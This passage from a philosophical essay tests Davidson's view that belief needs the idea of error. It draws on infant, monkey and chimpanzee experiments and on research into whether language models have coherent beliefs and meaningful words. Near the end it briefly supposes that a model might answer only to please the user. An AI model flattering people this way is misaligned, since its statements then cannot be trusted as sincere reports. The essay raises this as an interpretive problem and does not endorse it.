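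Later work has also made the behaviour itself less certain. Much of it used a different measure, based on where a child looks just before somebody acts. Victoria Southgate and two colleagues reported in 2007 that two-year-olds looked at the place where a mistaken person was about to reach. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to find this in two groups, one of 48 children and one of 78. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 children with the original films, and two of the original researchers took part. Only about half the children looked at the correct place even when the person had no false belief, so the films were a poor test of what children expect.

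ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers, therefore began with an easier question, whether toddlers distinguish between someone who knows where a thing is and someone who does not. Zimmer's *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025) describes the design in full. In a cartoon, one character chases another, which runs through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y and hides in a box at one of the two exits. The character being chased then moves to the box at the other exit. The chaser either watches all this or goes away and misses the hiding. The chaser then enters the tunnel and is out of sight for four seconds. An eye-tracker or webcam records which exit the viewer looks at.

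Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, report that where 703 adults looked depended on what the chaser knew, but this was not so for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. Toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to the correct exit when the task did not depend on what anyone knew, so they could follow the chase. The researchers leave open whether the toddlers did not understand what the chaser knew or understood it but did not show it in where they looked.

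The study did not repeat Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment, which used younger children and measured how long they looked afterwards. But looking time is also hard to interpret. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, point out that a longer look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that infant experiments rarely distinguish between these.

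The failed replications help Davidson a little, because they weaken one of the main reasons for thinking that children understand false belief before they have language. Even a clear success would not have settled the matter, because two-year-olds talk and fifteen-month-olds already understand some words. Davidson's condition was mainly about understanding others, so these children may partly meet it. Zimmer also found that 27-month-olds respond differently to speakers who say "know" and speakers who say "think". Monkeys and apes provide a clearer test.

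### Monkeys and apes

Drew Marticorena and colleagues published an experiment in 2011 with rhesus monkeys living freely on an island off Puerto Rico. Each monkey watched a person see a piece of fruit go into one of two boxes. The monkeys looked longer if she then reached into the wrong box. If the fruit had moved to the other box while she could not see it, they looked about equally long whichever box she chose. They seemed to expect a person who knew where the fruit was to find it, but to have no expectation about where a mistaken person would reach. A monkey using Perner and Ruffman's rule would have expected her to reach into the old box, so these monkeys apparently lacked even that rule.

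Great apes did better in a 2016 study by Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues, who showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. In one film, while a man was away, a figure in an ape suit moved a stone from one box to another and then took it away. When the man came back, roughly three quarters of the apes that looked towards either box looked first at the one where he would wrongly expect to find the stone. Since the stone was gone, they were not just looking at where it was. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, notes that researchers had generally thought that other animals could not do this.

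The apes could still have been using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tested for this in 2019 with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some apes learned up close that they could see through it, while others had a barrier that looked the same but was opaque. All the apes then watched a man go behind such a barrier while somebody moved an object he wanted. Only the apes whose own barrier had been opaque tended to look in anticipation at the place where he had last seen the object before going behind the barrier.

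This is better evidence than the earlier films provided, because both groups saw the same film, so nothing in it could explain the difference between them. The apes must have used their own experience of the barrier to work out what the man could see. A sceptic can accept this and say it shows that apes understand seeing, but not that they understand believing. An ape might treat the man as having lost contact with the object when the barrier came between them, and expect him to go where contact ended, without any idea that he believes the object is there.

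Films of this kind have also worked badly with children, which is a reason for caution about the results with apes. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* reports that apes succeeded in a test that did not depend on eye movements. When a person struggled to open a box, apes responded differently depending on whether he had seen somebody move the object he had put there. Earlier tests that required apes to act had found no reliable sign that they understood false belief. Hayashi and colleagues reported in 2020 that macaque monkeys looked at the correct place in advance when they saw films like those made for apes, so the result from Puerto Rico may not be conclusive.

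### Objects that do the impossible

Davidson was mainly interested in a creature's grasp of its own mistakes, and he looked to surprise for evidence of it. Psychologists had for years measured how long infants look at unexpected events. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson studied what infants do after seeing one. Eleven-month-olds watched, for example, a toy car roll down a ramp and apparently pass through a solid wall, or move off the end of a shelf and stay in the air. They could then play with the car and a new toy. According to the summary in *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events*, infants explored the car more if it had done something impossible, and were also more likely to learn something new about it. Those who had seen it go through the wall tended to bang it, while those who had seen it float tended to drop it.

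Psychologists still disagree about whether the visual differences between impossible and possible events could alone explain why infants look longer at the impossible ones, according to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*. Those differences would not so easily explain why an infant bangs one car and drops another. The infants seem to be testing the property that the car appeared to lack. Jasmin Perez and Feigenson found in 2022 that the extra interest disappeared if infants saw an explanation, such as a gap in the wall.

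But the infants were investigating the car. An infant who bangs it may want to know whether it is solid without thinking that she was wrong to expect it to stop. Similarly, a scientist can test the hardness of a strange rock without reflecting on her earlier opinions. To show that an infant had the idea of error, experimenters would need to find her checking how she came to expect the wrong thing, for instance by looking again at the wall she had seen only from one side.

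*Expecting the Unexpected* (Wu, Merrick and Gweon 2024) reports an experiment with 156 infants aged 12 to 18 months that comes closer to Davidson's triangle of two creatures and a shared object. An adult drew a ball from a box of red and white balls and looked at it before showing it to the infant. If she did not look surprised, infants looked longer when the ball was the rarer colour, as in earlier studies. If she did look surprised, this pattern disappeared or reversed. The infants had used her reaction to change what they expected. Davidson could say that the individual in his story who hides when a companion hides does the same, since an adult's surprised face may simply be a sign that something unusual is coming.

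### Declining a memory test

Robert Hampton tested whether monkeys know what they remember. In his 2001 experiment, two rhesus monkeys saw a picture on a screen and then waited. On most trials they could then take a memory test or decline it. If they took the test and picked out the picture they had seen, they got a peanut, and if they picked wrongly they got nothing. Declining always earned a less attractive food pellet. On other trials they had to take the test.

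The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they had to take, so they were declining the tests they were more likely to fail. They also declined more often after longer delays, and when Hampton showed no picture at the start. They had to choose before they saw the test, so they could not have been reacting to how hard it looked. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, reports that later experiments have confirmed the finding. In one of them, *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018), monkeys saw five images in a row and had to choose which of two had come first. They were less accurate when the two had appeared close together, and they tended to avoid those tests.

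A sceptic can say that a monkey discriminates between strong and weak memories just as it discriminates between bright and dim lights, and has learned which button brings the better reward in each case. The monkey would still be responding to a cue, though a more interesting one because it is internal. The cue also does not indicate error, since forgetting something does not require having a false belief about it. For example, a woman who has forgotten a telephone number knows that she cannot give it, but she has no false belief about the number.

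In another experiment, monkeys had to judge answers they had already given. Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace showed rhesus monkeys six pictures, then nine at once, one of which had been among the six. The monkey touched the picture it took to be familiar, then chose between two symbols. One brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong. The other brought a small reward either way. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that the monkeys chose the symbol for the small, certain reward more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

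A monkey that answers and then bets against its answer behaves much like someone who thinks she may be wrong, but a single feeling of familiarity could explain both choices. If the feeling is weak but still strong enough to pick out one picture, the monkey will touch that picture and then take the safe reward. It need not distinguish how familiar the picture seems from whether it has actually seen the picture. To show that the monkey draws this distinction, we would have to give it a reason to distrust a memory that still felt strong. Researchers have now done roughly this with chimpanzees, using sights and sounds instead of memories.

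### Discovering that the evidence was bad

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, reported five experiments at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. A researcher hid food in one of two boxes and gave a chimpanzee a clue about where the food was. The chimpanzee chose a box, got a clue that favoured the other one and could then change its choice. A weak clue might be the sound of something rattling when the researcher shook the box, and a strong clue might be a view of the food through a window. Fifteen chimpanzees took part in the first two experiments, according to the conference talk *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026). They changed their choice far more often when the first clue was the weaker of the two.

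This could be a matter of which clue attracts a chimpanzee more strongly, as Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, accepted. "You can revise your beliefs without really thinking about the evidence," he told Live Science, in *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*. The team therefore tested whether the chimpanzees kept track of the clues. When the researcher removed the box with the strong clue from a set of three, the chimpanzees chose the box with the weak clue over the one with none. Hearing the same rattle twice had less effect on them than hearing a rattle and then another piece of food dropping into the box, although they heard two noises in both cases.

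The last experiment matters most for Davidson. It involved 22 chimpanzees and had two versions, according to *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*. In one, the chimpanzee heard a rattle from a box and chose that box. The researcher then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In the other, the chimpanzee saw food in a box through blurry glass and chose that box. The researcher then revealed either a clear screen or a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it. The stone and the picture removed the reason for the first choice without showing that the other box contained food. The chimpanzees were much more likely to switch after the stone than after the leaf, and after the picture than after the clear screen. Engelmann told Krywko (2025), for *The evolution of rationality*, that about 18 of 20 chimpanzees followed the expected pattern.

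The result with the leaf rules out the simplest explanation, that chimpanzees give up on a box when something inedible comes out of it. They must have connected the stone with the noise they had heard earlier. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate evidence "within a reflective process".

However, a chimpanzee could do all this by thinking about boxes and stones. It hears a rattle and thinks there is food in the box. Then it sees the stone and thinks the stone made the rattle. It now has no reason to prefer that box, so it tries the other. These steps are impressive and involve causes, but none of them is a thought about having been wrong. The clerk with the ledger could likewise have a very good reason for each figure.

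The apple case is harder to explain in this way. A chimpanzee that chooses a picture of an apple as an apple, then turns away from it, has at least responded to the difference between how things look and how they are. It might have done so just by replacing "apple" with "flat thing". But we would credit a child in the same position with more, mainly because she could tell us what had happened.

Krupenye told Scientific American, in *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, that he thought the results showed a complex awareness. He was agnostic about its content, since it is unclear how an animal without language could represent the propositions that make up human beliefs. This is close to Davidson's doubt about the dog and the oak.

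### Learning to distrust a source

If a chimpanzee understood that the blurry glass had misled it, we would expect it to be more careful the next time it looked through blurry glass, even at something other than an apple. We would not expect this if it had merely replaced one idea about a box with another. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, looked for this kind of generalisation in 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. Two people took turns indicating which of two screens hid a reward. One person was always right and the other was right half the time. They first signalled by crouching at a screen, then by lifting something, and later by making a sound. An animal or child that had learned to distrust the unreliable person should have been suspicious as soon as that person used a new signal.

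None of the three groups did this. When the two people competed for their attention in later tasks, the children and animals chose the reliable person 49.78 per cent of the time, almost exactly what guessing would produce. The children, and to a lesser extent the animals, followed both people less as the experiment went on. They may have concluded that people in this game were not to be trusted, or just become unsure what to do.

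A creature that fails this test may still have the idea of error. Two-year-olds failed it too, and Davidson accepted that children who talk have beliefs. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* reports that adults can tell the sources apart, so the task is possible, but it may demand more memory and attention than intended. Blakey and colleagues also concede that a success would not have been decisive. If reflection develops from simpler abilities, the behaviour can presumably always be explained by those abilities alone.

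Two members of the team, Melis and Blakey (2025), turn this concession into an argument against views like Davidson's. In *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, they describe a new colleague, Sam, who says he will come to a meeting and does not, then does the same with lunch. Each time, you believe him and then change your mind. After a while you notice that the false beliefs all came from Sam, and you stop relying on what he says. To do this, you only need to be able to change your mind and to generalise. Melis and Blakey think a young child could come to think that a source is unreliable in the same way, before she can think about beliefs. She would then partly grasp what evidence is, and there would be no sharp break between her mind and an adult's.

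This is a plausible account of how a child might come to have the idea of error, which Davidson thought was probably beyond our powers to explain. But it needs an explanation of what the child means by "unreliable". If she means only that food is often missing from the places Sam points to, she has learned a fact about Sam and food, as a rat learns that a lever has stopped working. If she means that Sam makes people believe false things, she already has the concept of belief. Melis and Blakey place her between these two cases and grant that fully grasping the thought requires thinking about thoughts. Davidson could accept this and still regard her partial grasp as a step towards the idea of error rather than a simple form of it.

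### Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli's case for discontinuity

*Darwin's Mistake* (2008), by Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli, is the most thorough sceptical account of such experiments. They granted that animals represent what they perceive in rich detail and reason about it, but argued that only people can recognise that two situations share a structure when they do not look alike. For example, a man feeling in an empty pocket for his keys and a woman waiting on the wrong platform look different, but both are acting on a false belief. A creature that could not go beyond what it perceives might learn a rule about pockets and another about platforms, but it would never recognise both as cases of being mistaken.

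They also thought that the experiments then in use could not show otherwise. An animal can find out what another sees or believes only from something it can observe, such as which way the other is facing. So wherever we say that the animal inferred a belief from what it observed and used that belief to predict an action, a sceptic can say that it predicted the action directly from what it observed.

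One reply comes from Andrew Whiten, who had pointed out in the 1990s that an explanation can become more complicated if it leaves out the state between observation and action. Suppose there are four ways for an ape to learn that a rival has not seen some food, and four things it might do as a result. Linking each observation directly to each action takes sixteen rules. If all four observations lead to a single state, which then leads to all four actions, eight connections are enough. If an animal responded correctly to a fifth kind of observation the first time it encountered it, that would be strong evidence for the single state. This argument is a good reason to credit apes with more than a list of rules, though the state might represent only that the rival has not seen the food.

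Experiments since 2008 also count against the claim that animals cannot go beyond how things look. The apes that had tried the barrier used something they knew about it, which the film did not show, to predict what a man would do. The chimpanzees on Ngamba Island responded in much the same way to the stone and the picture. A noise made by a stone does not look or sound like a picture of an apple, but in both cases something seemed to be a sign of food and was not. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli could answer that the chimpanzees already knew that stones rattle and had some experience of pictures, and solved each problem separately. Further experiments could test that answer by using more kinds of misleading sign, including some that the animals had never encountered.

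### What could count against Davidson

Such experiments could refute Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, because these authors make a claim about what evolution happens to have produced. It is less clear that the experiments could refute Davidson, who can accept every result so far by saying that the animals discriminate, remember and infer causes extremely well but make no judgments.

Davidson's view is nevertheless more open to experimental challenge than this suggests. Suppose a chimpanzee chooses a box because it sees an apple through blurry glass, then discovers that the apple is only a picture. It then watches a second chimpanzee that has had only the blurry view. If the first chimpanzee now chooses the other box but expects the second to choose the one with the picture, it is using its own discovery to predict another's mistake. Suppose it does the same, without training, when the misleading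 sign is a rattle or a smell, and stops once the second chimpanzee has seen what is really in the box. A sceptic could still say it is following a rule, but the rule would have to be something like "others act on how things seem to them, which may not be how things are". It is hard to see how a creature could follow that rule in so many new cases without the idea of error.

*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports a weak result of this kind. In a related experiment, 22 chimpanzees chose between two boxes, with or without evidence of where the food was, and then saw a competitor choose the other box. They could tell whether the competitor had seen evidence, even when they could not see that evidence themselves. They changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. Unlike the two individuals in Davidson's story of the lion, these chimpanzees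 seem to give way to whichever is better placed to be right. But the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043, with the usual threshold at 0.05), and a competitor that has looked in a box may simply be a good sign of food.

Davidson could not easily dismiss a clear success by a chimpanzee. He took the remark "I thought it was an oasis" as good evidence that a speaker has the idea of error, so he would have to explain what the chimpanzee's behaviour lacks. He could reply that the speaker's remark belongs to a language in which she can say indefinitely many other things, whereas the chimpanzee has shown us only what it expects about food and boxes. But that reply would appeal to holism, and Davidson himself held that holism does not prove that thought needs language.

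Evidence can also indirectly challenge Davidson's claim that belief requires the idea of error. Chimpanzees have states that come from evidence, combine with their desires, grow stronger with independent support and are given up when that support fails. Searle and Carruthers would call such states beliefs, whether or not the chimpanzee knows that it has them. Davidson can decline to call them beliefs, as he did with the missile. But the more these states function like beliefs, the more he needs a reason that does not just repeat his definition.

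## Whether language models have connected beliefs and meaningful words, 2023–2026

An interpreter watching Malcolm's dog chase a cat had plenty of behaviour to go on but no sentences. A language model can give her as many sentences about cats as she likes, in many languages, but she cannot watch it chase anything. A model that takes in only text has also never perceived a cat.

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this across an enormous amount of text. In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers often ask people to rate the model's answers and then adjust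 the weights to make highly rated answers more likely.

One of Davidson's complaints about the computers of 1990 no longer applies. The computer with the airline timetable lacked general knowledge, whereas a language model of 2026 can answer questions about what a flight is, where Turin is and what to do if the airline cancels. But Davidson did not think that storing more sentences would be enough. He also required a computer's beliefs to cohere, and the computer to have learned from its own interactions with things.

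### From carrying information to having beliefs

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, begin with an observation like Davidson's about the printed timetable. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, or from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. They assume that a model has internal states that represent the world, and ask what would make some of those states beliefs.

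Hofweber and colleagues answer that a belief is defective if it is false. A man who falsely believes that he is the head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, whereas he would not have if he had only imagined it. Pre-training alone does not give a model any states that must meet this standard. If much of the training text repeats the myth that bulls hate the colour red, a state that leads the model to continue the myth is doing what training shaped it to do, and is not defective because the myth is false. Fine-tuning can change this. If people reward true answers, training keeps some states partly because they help to produce such answers, and Hofweber and colleagues think that these states can be beliefs.

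Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they take to be true. If all the raters believed the myth about bulls, they would reward the model for repeating it. Harnad faced the same problem with a trainer who misreads the pictures shown to a pigeon. Davidson would also object that fine-tuning may give a model's states a standard, as the engineers gave one to the robot that was meant to stay out of bogs, without giving the model any grasp of it. Unlike Hofweber and colleagues, Davidson required this grasp.

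States that are supposed to be true are also supposed to be consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. But unlike the world people learn from, the text a model learns from often contradicts itself. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only pre-training has no obligation to be consistent, but that a model fine-tuned for truth does, and is irrational if it contradicts itself. Davidson demanded more consistency, since he thought a creature that contradicted itself about everything would have no beliefs at all, rather than irrational ones.

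The obligation extends to credences, or degrees of belief. It is not obvious that a model has any, because its probabilities are about the next token and not about Turin. Hofweber and colleagues propose to ask the model whether something is the case and look at the probabilities it gives to possible replies. If A is the total probability of all the ways of agreeing and D is the total probability of all the ways of disagreeing, then:

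credence = A / (A + D)

Suppose we ask a model whether Turin is in Italy. It gives a probability of 0.72 to "yes", "indeed" and other ways of agreeing, 0.08 to ways of disagreeing, and 0.20 to everything else, such as a refusal to discuss the matter. Its credence that Turin is in Italy is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. We then ask whether Turin is *not* in Italy, and it gives 0.15 to agreeing and 0.45 to disagreeing, so its credence that Turin is not in Italy is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45), or 0.25. The two credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.15.

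The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, shows what is wrong with this. For each proposition, we take the difference between the credence and the truth (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false), square it, and add up the results, so lower scores are better. Since Turin is in Italy, the model scores 0.1² + 0.25², or 0.0725. Credences of 0.825 and 0.175, which add up to 1, would have scored about 0.061. They would also have scored better if Turin were not in Italy, with about 1.361 against the model's 1.373. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are more accurate whatever the world is like. So if a model's states are supposed to be true, there is a reason for them to be coherent that doesn't depend on which propositions are true.

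The measure captures only the beliefs that a model's answers reveal, and it fails if the model answers contrary to what it believes. An actual contradiction is also hard to interpret, because the model may have learned it from contradictory text. To address this, Peter Hase and colleagues trained a new model on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control. The model's probabilities followed how incoherent the text was. Hofweber and colleagues think this largely supports the idea that rational norms affect models, though one would also expect it of a system that merely learns its text.

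### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Davidson's interpreter works from what a speaker says and does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this method suits language models badly. It is unclear whether a model has preferences, and we cannot measure its confidence by offering it a bet, because it cannot collect any winnings. But researchers can inspect and change every number inside a model, which they cannot do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false. They set four conditions for calling such a state belief-like, and a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

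Accuracy requires the marks to be mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to be right. Coherence requires them to fit together, so a model that marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true also marks "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Uniformity requires the same kind of mark for cities, numbers and plants, so that someone who can read it on one subject can read it on another. Use requires the model to rely on the marks when it produces text. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, and researchers switch its mark for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model uses the mark, its advice should get worse.

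Herrmann and Levinstein connect accuracy with Davidson's principle of charity, and coherence with his view that a belief cannot exist in isolation from other beliefs. They include uniformity mainly because it would make a model's beliefs easier to find.

An early failure shows why they do not rely on accuracy alone. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes, small separate programs that use only a model's internal activity to predict whether the sentence it is processing is true. The probes did well, but none of the sentences contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly chance. The probes had apparently detected something that correlates with truth only in sentences without "not", much as the pigeons that sorted heart videos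 had learned about a red patch. This failure of the probes does not show that the models had contradictory beliefs.

Later work has overcome many of these problems. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes research that found two patterns of activity in language models. One depends on whether a sentence contains a negation, and the other tracks truth more generally, even on topics the researchers had not used to find it.

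Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, has a more ambitious aim, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take in the facts about a model's workings and list its beliefs, goals and other attitudes from moment to moment. For a system playing chess, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with a credence of 0.8 that a certain move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers contrasts Davidson's radical interpreter, who has to work from behaviour, with the one that the philosopher David Lewis described in a reply to Davidson in 1974. Lewis allowed his interpreter to use every physical fact about a person. Chalmers wants to use every computational fact about a model, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. (The contrast is a little too sharp, since Davidson's interpreter also studies a speaker's surroundings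 and, with a computer, its history.)

Davidson thought that no such method could be general. He compared a description of a computer's internal states to his list of numbered goats, which doesn't help anyone classify the next animal. A probe that works on new subjects is evidence against him, because it correctly classifies sentences unlike those it was trained on. Davidson could reply that researchers had already sorted the training sentences into true and false, so the probe extends their interpretation rather than replacing it. That is true of the training, but it doesn't explain why the probe works on new subjects. Even if a probe finds what a model marks as true, this doesn't show that the mark is a belief.

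The best-known evidence that models have connected internal representations comes from the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it a description of the board or the rules. The model learned to produce legal moves. Using a probe, the researchers could determine from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they edited the activity to represent a different position, the model's moves changed to suit that position.

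Even semantic opacity has a counterpart here. Friedman and Duede note that researchers get very different results if they search the model's activity for "my piece" and "your piece" instead of "black" and "white". On any one turn, both pairs of words sort the pieces the same way, but "my" and "your" swap colours each turn. Experimenters can therefore find out which description the model's activity follows, whereas Davidson doubted that anything could settle how the dog thought of the oak. He would still compare the model's record of the board to the rat's record of the maze, which the rat can use without thinking of it as a record.

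Holism suggests another test. If a model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, changing this belief should change others. Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered part of the model GPT-J so that it placed the tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the change had spread. But when the researchers gave it the beginning of a sentence about a tower in Rome, it did not name the Eiffel Tower. The model also seemed to handle "cheese" and the French word "fromage" quite separately. These results look more like a few connected habits with words than one belief about a tower.

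Newer models have more connections of this kind. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, researchers who traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 found that a concept activated the same core features in English, French and Chinese. The model also combined separately stored facts to answer a question. Since Davidson allowed large gaps and some contradictions in people's beliefs, it is hard to see how he could deny that a model like this has beliefs just because its web of beliefs was too small or too loose.

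### Friedman and Duede's reply

Friedman and Duede argue that looking inside a model is not enough to show that a state is a belief. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A couple planning a wedding may accept that every guest will come, and order food for them all, while believing that several won't. What they accept fits with their other plans and guides what they do, so it can meet the conditions of coherence and use. We find out that they don't believe it by changing the circumstances, such as by asking them to bet on the number of guests. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, while what people accept varies with what is at stake.

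If a probe finds that a model marks a sentence as true, the model may believe the sentence or merely accept it for the conversation. To tell the difference, Friedman and Duede recommend watching how the model's behaviour changes with its instructions, the wording of requests, the earlier conversation and the tools available to it. They compare this with research on electric fish, which find things in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Scientists had studied the fish with signals that covered the whole body. They had to watch fish catch prey to learn that such signals were mainly attempts at communication and that prey produced much narrower ones. They then discovered a mechanism in the fish for filtering the narrow signals.

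This supports Davidson's method better than his conclusions. Friedman and Duede think behaviour should come first, and they see a place for research on a model's internal workings. But they think scientists can answer many practical questions about models without deciding whether models have mental states. For Davidson, an interpreter who could make good sense of everything a creature said and did would already have found out what it believed.

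### Plans, goals and unstable answers

Beliefs also have to work together with desires. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is a strong case that language models represent the world. A model's internal states carry information about things, affect what it produces, and often combine as a person's thoughts would. They also mirror relations between things. For example, given a few numerical colour codes matched with names for reds, GPT-3 could match other codes with names for blues. Training also selected these states because they helped the model succeed. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether any of this amounts to belief, because they think beliefs must also help explain actions.

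Their best evidence about action comes from coding agents, which are language models with access to files, web browsers and other tools. An agent asked for a new feature may write a plan, change several files, run a test and try something else when the test fails. We naturally explain this by saying that it wants to satisfy the request and believes the fault is in a certain file. Malcolm explained the dog's behaviour in much the same way, but the agent, unlike the dog, can also tell us which file it means and why.

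Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for caution. A user sets the agent's goals, and many agents begin each session with no memory of earlier ones. Pre-training, fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence what an agent does, so its apparent goals may be a patchwork. The user's role seems the least important reason, since a builder who follows an architect's drawings still wants the wall to be straight. The lack of memory is more serious for a view like Davidson's, which requires a thinker to have a past, but a person who forgot each day's events overnight would not lose all her beliefs.

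The most serious problem, in their view, is that a model may answer differently when somebody slightly rewords a question. One possible reply is that each session produces a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the answers, and only what the model says changes.

The second reply would make a model much harder to interpret. Davidson's interpreter relies on sincere assertions. If a model always answers to please, its assertions are evidence of what it expects her to like. She could try to allow for this, as we do with flatterers, but we can identify a flatterer because we already understand many sincere speakers of the same language. Hofweber and colleagues' measure of credence has the same weakness, since it also starts from the model's answers.

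### Whose meaning the words carry

Davidson warned that the words on a computer's screen might carry only the programmer's meaning. But nobody wrote most of the sentences a language model produces. These sentences might take their meaning from the many people who wrote the model's training text, they might mean something to the model, or they might have no meaning until somebody reads them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the last of these views. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." She may be talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and her intention determines which. If she mistakes a cricket bat for an animal, what she says is false, even if everyone who hears her sees the cricket bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this point to all words, because any string of sounds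 or letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like Sita's sentence, the trail would mean nothing. We could still read it by pretending that an English speaker had written it. They call the meaning we would find this way "ersatz meaning", and think a model's output has no other kind.

The intentions Hattiangadi and Schoubye require are modest. A child can have them without having the concept of meaning, as long as a thought about bats explains why she says "bat". They argue that a model has nothing like these intentions, since it turns text into numbers that are the same for "bat" whether the text is about caves or cricket. It learns only which numbers tend to follow which others. They point out that the same kind of system can learn from images or protein structures, so it has no information that its numbers stand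 for words.

This accurately describes how a model begins to process a word, but not what happens next. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each word starts with a fixed list of numbers, which the model changes layer by layer based on the surrounding words. By the later layers, the numbers for "bat" in a sentence about caves can differ from those in a sentence about cricket. If the same internal features are active for a concept in three languages and affect what the model produces, it is at least possible that some of them play the role that Hattiangadi and Schoubye assign to Sita's thought.

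A more difficult objection involves an imagined community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its members produced exactly the same text as we do, a model trained on their text would learn the same weights as one trained on ours. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that a model responds to the statistics of text, not its meaning. But Putnam's doubles on Earth and Twin Earth are also alike inside, and they mean different things by "water". An externalist can say the two models likewise mean different things because they learned from different communities.

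Davidson's principle of charity also makes the other community harder to imagine. If its members used "cat" for dogs and otherwise spoke as we do, they would write that cats bark. They could produce our text with very different meanings only if they lived in a very different world or were wrong about almost everything, and Davidson thought that nobody could be wrong about almost everything. So the statistics of a community's text depend more on what it is talking about than the objection assumes.

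Externalism may allow a model to borrow its meanings from other speakers. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false, but she can still refer to Peano because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can refer in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer, following Kripke, that a borrower must intend to use the name as others do, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor.

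Davidson would also have worried that a model given only text would have to borrow all its words. He thought that speakers can acquire many words through other words, but not the most basic ones. Lucy can borrow a name because she already understands words such as "person", which she learned from dealing with people.

### Photocopies and newly coined names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin by defending the view that models only pass on other people's meanings. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared models to libraries and printing presses. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to him, although nobody intended to make it. The copy's meaning is derivative because it depends on the original's.

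Models often produce sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that these can have derivative meaning too. They imagine a simple program that replaces any name in a sentence with another from a list. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The words inherit their meanings from earlier uses, and the program reliably preserves the grammar that makes them a sentence. A program that happened to produce the same sentence by picking words at random would have produced meaningful words but not a meaningful sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning but reply that a photocopier preserves what an author intended, whereas a model's new sentence has no author whose intention it could preserve.

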